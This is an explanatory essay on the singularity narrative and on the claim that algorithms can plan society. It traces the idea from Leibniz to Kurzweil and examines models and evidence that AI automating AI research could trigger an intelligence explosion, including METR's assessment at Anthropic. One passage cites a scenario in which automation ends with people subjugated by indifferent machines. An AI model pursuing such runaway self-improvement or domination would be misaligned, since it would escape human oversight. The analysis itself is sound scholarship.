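# The singularity narrative and the claim that algorithms can calculate and plan everything

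## The argument and its origins

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. The singularity narrative is the story that this point is near, inevitable and, in its optimistic form, good. It is often accompanied by the calculability claim, the idea that algorithms can calculate and plan everything that matters in running a society. Together, the two form an argument for handing decisions over to machines.

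In September 2026, the political scientist José Marichal (2026) returned to the question of whether algorithms can know people completely in *Is Humanity an Engineering Problem?* He was prompted by a report in which two of the three "godfathers of AI" and twenty other researchers forecast an "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does the research that improves AI.

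### The premises

Spelled out, the combined argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI will soon improve itself. Machines will take over the research that produces better machines, and their intelligence will outgrow that of people.
2. Nobody can stop this.
3. Human judgement is costly and error-prone. Judgement here means deciding what a case is, what matters in it and what to do, where no fixed rule settles the question.
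4. Society is computable. With enough data and computing power, algorithms can calculate and plan whatever matters in running it.
5. So decisions should pass from people to algorithms.

The claims that AI will improve itself and that this is inevitable are about the future of machines. The claims that human judgement is faulty and that society can be computed are about the present world, and their truth does not depend on future AI research. A singularity could therefore arrive in a society that no algorithm can plan, and a government could hand its decisions to ordinary software that never improves itself. More intelligent machines would help a planner who lacks reasoning or computing power, but they would not by themselves supply unrecorded facts or settle what a society should aim at.

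The conclusion also depends on two unstated premises. The first is that algorithms make fewer or less serious errors than humans at the same task, since human error alone does not favour algorithms. The second is that people ought to want the results algorithms are good at producing, since claims about what is or will be cannot by themselves establish what should be.

Both halves of the argument assume that intelligence is computable. *Three AI Futures*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that forecasts of human-level AI rest on this assumption, although nobody knows how to describe practical skill, common sense or the background that people find obvious in a form a computer can process. This objection is weaker against the singularity than it looks, because a machine can match people's results without a description of how people reach them. It has more force against the calculability claim,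 because a planner needs facts about people that they may be unable to state.

### Algorithms, predictions, decisions and plans

An algorithm is a procedure of exact steps that turns an input into an output. For example, a baker deciding how many loaves to make for Saturday might average the sales of the last four Saturdays and add a tenth if the forecast is dry. If those sales were 96, 104, 110 and 90, the average is 100, and the algorithm gives 110 for a dry day. That figure is a prediction of sales, a statement about what will happen. How many loaves to bake is a decision, a choice among actions, and the prediction does not determine it. Given the same prediction, the baker might make 125 loaves to avoid turning customers away, or 100 to avoid waste. A plan is a set of decisions made in advance so that they fit together. The baker's plan might have the flour arrive on Thursday so that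 the assistant can start kneading at four on Saturday morning.

A planner, whether a baker or a ministry, has five tasks. The first is to collect knowledge, such as that a street fair will close the road. The second is to predict what will happen under each option. The third is to compute the best combination of actions, which is easy for one kind of loaf but hard for thousands of products that compete for the same ovens and drivers. The fourth is to cope with people's reactions. Once customers learn that the shop halves its prices at five, they come at five, and the old sales figures no longer apply. The fifth is to choose a goal, since making a high profit and having bread for every regular customer require different numbers of loaves.

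The strongest version of the calculability claim requires algorithms to do all five for a whole society, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. For example, a perfect forecast of Saturday's sales does not settle whether to aim for more profit or less waste.

### The dream of calculation

The hope of replacing argument with calculation is much older than the computer. The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) wanted to construct a "universal characteristic", a script whose signs stand for ideas instead of words. *The Logic of Leibniz* (Couturat, 2012), a translation of a French study from 1901, explains how it was meant to work. Each simple idea gets a sign, and the signs combine as the ideas do, so the written form of a complex concept shows how it is composed. Reasoning then becomes the manipulation of signs by mechanical rules,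 as in algebra. In a letter of 1679 or 1680, Leibniz imagined a writing "by means of which we could calculate in every sort of matter". He regarded arithmetic and algebra as samples that proved the scheme was possible, and Couturat considers Leibniz's infinitesimal calculus the most successful sample.

Calculation would then settle disputes. *Infinitesimal Calculus* (Henle and Kleinberg, 1979) quotes a passage in which two philosophers have no more need to quarrel than two accountants. They pick up their pens and say, "Let us calculate." Before they can calculate, however, both philosophers must agree on the simple ideas and the signs for them, and many disputes about how to run a society are about what the basic terms should be.

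Leibniz's scheme was a method of reasoning, and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace added foresight. In his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), he imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and could analyse all these data. It would know the past and the future with certainty. Laplace used this idea to explain why people need probabilities, because he thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from such an intellect. The intellect also has an easier task than a planner, because it only observes and its forecasts don't affect the world it predicts.

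By the early twentieth century, faith in calculability had become part of everyday life. In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture at the University of Munich, the sociologist Max Weber (1917) gave the example of a streetcar passenger who relies on the car without knowing what makes it move. In Weber's view, modern people know no more about the conditions of their lives than people in simpler societies did, but they think they could find out if they wished, because "one can, in principle, master all things by calculation". He called this a "knowledge or belief" without saying how much of it was knowledge.

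Later writers quote Weber for the idea of a calculable world, but he also put limits on calculation. He argued that it needs an idea of what to calculate, and that neither a merchant nor a mathematician can produce such ideas at will. He also held that people can use science to learn which means lead to a given end, and with what side effects, but not to choose the end, so calculation cannot settle what a planner should aim for. Medicine, for example, presupposes that doctors should preserve life and reduce suffering, but does not address when life is worth living.

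After the Second World War, cybernetics, the general study of control in machines and living things, including people, carried the ambition to calculate and plan everything into engineering. The scholar Eglė Rindzevičiūtė explains that cybernetics treated control as a problem of communication, with probabilistic prediction as its mechanism. Marichal criticises the present-day version, which holds that human behaviour is knowable given enough data, storage and computing power, and that a person who fits no pattern is merely a harder problem. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, gives supporters only weak evidence about people, who, unlike proteins, can change their behaviour when they learn of a prediction.

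Weber's passenger could have learned how the streetcar worked, but large neural networks are so complex that even specialists cannot explain how they arrive at an output. That part of Weber's belief no longer holds, and Marichal objects that these networks put prediction ahead of understanding.

### The idea of a singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. The word's use in discussions of the human future goes back to *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technological progress with his friend von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing. The pace suggested that "some essential singularity in the history of the race" lay ahead, after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. The passage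 does not mention machines more intelligent than people.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician Irving John Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, engineers could then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to develop explosively at that stage, which he guessed would come in 1978.

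In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument gives good reason to think that such a machine could improve on itself, but it does not establish how fast this would happen, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before.

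In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) combined Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine with von Neumann's term "singularity". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, but he did not think it had to come from AI alone. Computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

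The inventor Ray Kurzweil then gave the story its best-known form, an optimistic one. As the critical book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* recounts, Kurzweil expects AI to do everything any human can by 2029. By 2045 he expects people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) argues from an exponential trend in technology that the singularity is coming, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps the 2029 date. The 2005 book already describes the merger, so the later book changes the emphasis at most, although Communications of the ACM treats it as a change of mind, from machines that replace humanity to machines that merge with it.

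### Foresight on both sides of the wall

The two traditions conflict. Vinge defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and reported that science-fiction writers, whose job is to extrapolate, felt "an opaque wall across the future". According to the calculability claim, forecasts will be accurate enough to plan by. Anyone who fully accepts both must also accept that a long-range plan made today will stop being valid at the singularity, which is supposed to be close. Kurzweil avoids the conflict by dropping Vinge's idea that we can't see past the singularity. He describes life after it in some detail, with no poverty or disease and with people living as long as they like.

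A defender of both ideas can reply that only human models fail. Vinge's own analogy supports this reading. People can work through "what if" cases in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, and machines would run such simulations faster still. A superhuman planner might then predict what humans cannot. But people without a working model of the future would have nothing to check the plan against. The planner would also have to predict the behavior of other machines that are as capable as itself and still improving. Good assumed this second difficulty away. He wanted a single "oracle" under the control of the United Nations, and supposed that an American and a Russian machine, if they came first, would decide to link themselves into one.

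Other writers thought that Vinge had overstated how hard it would be to predict what follows the singularity. In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor argues that even if later minds were as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, we might still predict some simple aspects of their behaviour, perhaps from general principles of selection and evolution. That seems fair, but it supports only coarse forecasts, and planning a health service or a food supply requires much more detailed ones.

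Planners could also try to control what they cannot foresee. The physicist Freeman Dyson, recalling a talk that von Neumann gave around 1950 on computers and the weather, summed up this hope in a line that Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* reproduces: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Meteorologists soon had reason for doubt. A history from the American physics organisation AIP quotes an authority who wrote in 1957 that disturbances too small to observe could grow into large weather systems within days, which limited how far ahead detailed predictions could reach. Applied to a society, the same strategy would mean restricting what people do to make them more predictable, which requires power over them that calculation cannot supply.

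### Who holds which premise

Few authors hold every premise in its strongest form. Good came close in 1962. He expected self-improving machines within two decades and thought that, if properly motivated, they could make "useful political and economic suggestions". He thought they would have to make such suggestions to compensate for the overpopulation and unemployment they would cause. But he wrote of suggestions, which people could decline, and he acknowledged that his expectations might be wrong and that machines might prove to be only superb at retrieving information.

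Kurzweil fully accepts the first two premises, that the singularity is near and that nothing will prevent it. His claim about what can be calculated concerns individual people. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his view that a person is "a mind file" and describes his plan to re-create his dead father from DNA, other people's memories and fifty boxes of papers. Even if that worked, it would fall far short of a method for running an economy.

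Vinge's claim of inevitability was conditional: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He took seriously the possibility that it cannot, for instance because single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed. He was also wary of handing over decisions, and wanted decision-support systems in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user. He remarked that software for group decisions would, in politics, "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

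Von Neumann is the clearest case of someone who accepted that progress was unstoppable but rejected the claim that everything can be calculated. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he argued that technical progress was accelerating and that attempts to forbid parts of it would fail. He had no doubt that computers would serve "logistical, economic, and other planning". Yet he held that the social effects of new technology are "not a priori predictable" and that most first guesses about them are wrong. The only safety he could offer was "an intelligent exercise of day-to-day judgment". Ulam found most of von Neumann's own guesses about the Second World War and the events before it amazingly correct. But after 1945 von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, and when it did not come, Ulam suspected that he had taken too rational a view of history.

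In *The Last AI of Humanity* (2024), S. M. Sohn describes four levels of automation: office assistants, autonomous agents, companies run by AI, and an AI president, bureaucracy and congress. Sohn expects this automation to bring abundance at almost no cost, without requiring a machine of general human-level intelligence. Communications of the ACM, which discusses the book, argues that the same path could end with people subjugated by machines that do not care about them.

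Irina Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, accepts only the premise about human judgement, and only conditionally. Spiegel doubts that growing computing power is enough to produce a singularity. But if algorithmic recommendations lead to statistically much better results, for example in health care, people may have to trust them without understanding them. Spiegel also finds that the main ethical theories contradict one another when programmers try to combine them in a machine, which leaves open what the algorithms should aim for.

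## How AI that improves AI could shorten the path

Kurzweil arrived at his dates by extrapolating the long record of falling computing costs to the point where machines would match the human brain. He thought the data showed doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. But Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Kurzweil did not expect anything to become infinite, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

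A trend line does not explain why growth should continue, or why more computing should bring more intelligence. Most current writers rely instead on Good's idea that machines will do the research that improves machines. Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that combines the two approaches. In the model, AI supplies all the labour behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing speeds. Each doubling would make the digital researchers twice as fast and so halve the time to the next one. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the third six months, and the speed would become infinite after four years. In practice, new chips need new production lines, which take years to build, so recent work concentrates on software. Developers can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, using the computers they already have.

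### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the report that prompted Marichal's essay, sets out the software version of the argument. It argues that an intelligence explosion is possible and calls the evidence preliminary. Some of its authors work for OpenAI or Anthropic, which are both trying to automate their own research.

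The loop starts when AI systems take over research tasks such as writing code and running experiments. Their work makes the next systems more capable or reduces the computing power they need. The same computers can then do more or better research, which leads to the next improvement. As AI takes over more tasks from people, each advance speeds up a larger share of the work.

The workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, a token being a word or part of a word. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level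 AI will need no more computing power than today's systems. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson warn in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that early systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

Diminishing returns work against the speedup from AI that improves AI. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months, and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up.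 Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if the difficulty grows faster than the number of copies.

### A simple model

The returns to research effort, written r, measure this balance. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing. Let I be the cumulative research input, meaning all the research effort so far. In suitable units, the model says that

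A = I^r

so each doubling of I brings r doublings of A. With r = 1.5, for example, doubling all the research ever done makes the software about 2.8 times as efficient.

After full automation, the researchers are copies of the software running on a fixed stock of computers, so they add research input at a rate proportional to A. To double A, they must multiply I by 2^(1/r), so each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the workforce also doubles each time, so each doubling lasts 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

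If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives the following times in months:

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 7.1 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Third | 8.5 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Fourth | 10.1 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Fifth | 12.0 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Total for infinitely many | infinite | infinite | 29 |

With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing. With r = 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the last. The times form a geometric series with a finite sum, 6 / (1 − 0.794), or about 29 months. Efficiency therefore goes to infinity at a definite date in the model, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

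### Why the date is not a forecast

Most of the growth in the model happens just before that date. With r = 1.5, the first thousandfold gain in efficiency takes about 26 months, the next under three months, and the one after that eight days. Growth can accelerate this much because the equation keeps r constant and includes no physical limits or minimum time for building a new system. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches the limits of what the hardware can do, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

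Ord shows that the infinity also depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real systems improve in rounds, in which developers design a system, train it and use it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If no round can be shorter than one month, at most 29 rounds fit into 29 months, and finitely many finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. A true singularity would require the generation time to fall towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period, which Ord considers highly unlikely.

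Ord finds a different course more plausible. Progress would start at its present exponential rate and speed up as automation shortened each round of improvement. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would continue at a steady exponential rate, faster than today's, and then level off as the systems approached some ceiling. The ceiling could come from the hardware, the type of algorithm or a lack of training data, and it might be far below the limits of intelligence. The simple model could still describe the middle of this course well, as an exponential curve describes the early growth of bacteria in a dish.

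Progress could be fast even in a fizzle. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is only 0.7 but automation has already cut the first doubling time to one month. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about thirty times as efficient in under a year. Progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 1, but how far AI gets in the first year also depends on its initial speed.

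### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r while people still do much of the work by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. If efficiency doubles three times while cumulative effort doubles twice, r is 1.5. Forethought collected such estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

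Eth and Davidson first put the value between about 1 and 4, to account for some kinds of progress that these figures leave out, such as entirely new capabilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power had grown throughout the period the data covered but would stay fixed in their scenario. Values in that range could lead to either a fizzle or an explosion. They concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" unless people prevented it.

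Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, whose central values for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. For two of the three, the 90% interval extends below 1. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. Progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. The calculation assumes that AI has fully automated the research, that r stays at its estimated level and that no other bottleneck appears.

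The figure of 17 months depends on more than r. Chan and colleagues use a more general model, which doesn't assume that the pace of progress is proportional to the number of researchers. The estimates they average imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by about 2.6. In the standard economic model, as Ord describes it, doubling the number of researchers at most doubles the pace, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If the pace is proportional to the number of researchers, as in the simple model above, the same r of about 1.4 gives a tenfold speed-up after about 23 months. That is still fast, but the difference shows how sensitive such dates are to assumptions for which there is little data.

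The inputs are also rough. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, so the result depends on where they draw the field's boundaries. Most estimates also measure the cost of training a system to a given level, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the cost of running it. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the 2026 report, so the two studies do not independently support each other.

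### Computing power, data and training time

Testing new software ideas takes computing power. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove this obstacle by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for training runs by the same factor. But small experiments might be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth as much computing power. Nobody has shown that small tests will remain as informative for much larger or very different systems.

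Growth in computing power may also have inflated the estimates of r. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains in big training runs but much smaller gains in small ones. Some of the progress credited to research may therefore have come from more computing power. In that case, r would be lower if the number of AI researchers grew while the number of computers stayed the same.

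Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Developers have partly avoided this limit in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts and learn from automatic checks on them. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an AI agent can change a program, run it and measure the result. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A feedback loop could therefore make AI much better at AI research without making it equally good at everything else.

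Training also takes time, currently three months or more for the largest systems. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion more than prevent it, since developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became thirty times as efficient, they could make the next system ten times as large and still train it in a third of the time. They could also improve existing systems without retraining them from the start. Ord agrees that some rounds of improvement can be very short, as when an AI rewrites the software tools around it in seconds. But these tools are a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so rewriting them repeatedly would soon stop producing gains.

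### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

In the simple model, researchers are interchangeable, so enough weak ones always equal one strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research that AI gets from each unit of computing on those tasks.

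In this model, an explosion needs fast progress in both the efficiency and the capability of AI. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less computing power for the tasks it can do, but the tasks left to people still limit the pace of the whole project. Improving only capability spreads the same computers over more tasks, so the total amount of AI labour does not grow. An explosion does not require full automation, provided the share of work left to people shrinks fast enough.

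Tadepalli combines several estimates of how quickly the computing needed for a fixed task has fallen, which together imply that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies grow about 2.4-fold a year. Comparing the two growth rates gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

Tadepalli measures capability by time horizon, a statistic from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. Judging by the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computing power, Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45, far above the threshold.

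Both numbers are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and 49% of them led to an explosion. That share depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability that an explosion will happen. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is firmer, because efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth led to one.

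A return just above 1 would also be too low to compress years of progress into months. In the simple model with r = 1.07, each doubling takes only about 4% less time than the last. If the first doubling took six months, progress would take about ten years to become ten times as fast. Tadepalli's model could still make an explosion look more likely than it is, because it leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and training.

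### How much of the research AI does now

Some of this automation has already happened. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures according to which AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI had automated it. The company published the totals but not the task list or the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check the totals.

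The share of work that AI does is not a measure of how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, the whole would go at most 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks that people still lead, or smaller, because some work has to wait for experiments to finish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly argues that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, reveal a lot about what systems can do, but that only evidence from inside the companies can show how much AI speeds up its own development.

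Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team examined internal performance data, computing use, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. As Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

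This is the most direct evidence so far that the loop is already speeding up progress, but it is hard to judge from outside. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

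Surveys of employees are weaker evidence. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey's small sample and framing, and noted that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up. Even accurate answers would not establish how much faster AI itself improves, because faster staff still have to wait for computers. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had put the requirement at roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed.

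METR's tests of public models also point to fast progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original tests had shown time horizons doubling every four months. METR then added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If deciding what to investigate remains a human task, it could become the bottleneck that Tadepalli's model describes.

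Google DeepMind gave a more modest account of its research in October 2026. According to Decrypt's report *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company saw no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed an unusually strong result from one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. However, The News International reported in late November on an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains.

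The two statements can both be true. The interview came later, and AI can contribute a great deal to progress without speeding it up. As ideas get harder to find, a lab needs more and more research to keep its old pace, and AI may be supplying the extra research. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI's contribution to research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, when AI did far less of the research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason step by step before they answer.

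### Forecasts and doubts

METR's assessment of Anthropic led some forecasters to bring their dates forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Most of their simple extrapolations of recent trends put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

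Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' main model had put the probability of a speed-up as large as the one they infer from METR's work below 4%. Such a surprise is a good reason both to revise the forecast and to distrust the model, and they could not establish why it had failed. Their new dates depend heavily on one assessment whose plausible range runs from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

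Others expect a much longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The two forecasts differ more over how likely a fast path is than over whether one exists.

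Opinion among researchers also varies with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff of the leading companies. Company staff see unreleased systems, but they have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. The sample cannot show how common either view is, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and other participants had recommended some of them. The interviews also took place before most of the automation that Anthropic reports.

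In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the growth assumptions. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and that physical resources run out. He adds that large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller increases in performance. He concludes that the claim that machines will quickly become many times as intelligent as people needs strong evidence, and that its philosophical defenders have not supplied it.

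Research on r partly answers this criticism because it accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. It estimates whether a growing AI workforce can outpace that difficulty, and most central estimates are above 1, which implies that it can. However, many of the intervals include values below 1, and the estimates do not cover Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. Greater efficiency also does not translate directly into greater intelligence. Ord notes that such models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that there is still no proper model of an intelligence explosion itself. The evidence makes rapid acceleration a serious possibility, but it does not establish the stronger claim that Thorstad rejects.

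Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raise a different doubt in their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, arguing that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will end in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits METR's results.

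Supporters of the feedback argument can reply that AI research is unusually easy to check. Chan and colleagues point out that it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and that the companies that would automate it know the work better than anyone. The loop could therefore speed up inside a few laboratories even if AI remained poor at open-ended work elsewhere. But Chan and colleagues also accept that even superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology as a whole, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. A laboratory could make years of software progress in months while hospitals, for example, remained slow to adopt new systems.

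## From possible to inevitable

The second premise of the combined argument is that nobody can stop AI from outgrowing human intelligence. This is a stronger claim than saying that AI will very probably do so. A person can expect an intelligence explosion and still think that governments or companies could prevent it, as many who warn of one do. Eth and Davidson's estimate and Lifland and colleagues' forecast, for example, apply only if nobody intervenes.

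*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) calls people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and divides them by how certain they are. Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is probable. Fisher and Severini count the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the weak ones. He thinks the change depends on current technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and that neither is guaranteed.

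Three arguments for inevitability often appear together. Strong technological determinism is the view that inventions arrive in an order people cannot choose. The race argument is that competition forces everyone to continue, including those who would prefer to stop. The trend argument is that progress has accelerated for so long that it will keep accelerating.

### A fixed order of invention

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) combine determinism with the race argument. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that every invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depends on lens grinding, so inventions form a tree that nobody designed. Once the prerequisites for an invention exist, someone soon makes it. They think people can hold back a technology that has good substitutes, such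 as nuclear power, but not one that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

They place AI that replaces workers in this last group. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They conclude that people can only choose whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to build it, and they favour hastening it because they expect it to bring great wealth and longer lives. Even if full automation is inevitable, it may not come soon. Erdil's median date for it is 2040.

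The Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, published a point-by-point rebuttal. Drago's *Technocalvinism* names the view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago objects that the view frees those who build a technology from blame for its effects. He also points out that Mechanize is recruiting, and that a company has little need to persuade engineers to work on something that will happen anyway. Drago has a commercial interest too, since he co-founded a company that builds AI to assist people instead of replacing them.

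The best evidence for determinism is simultaneous invention. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for making aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who considered such multiple discoveries the normal pattern in science.

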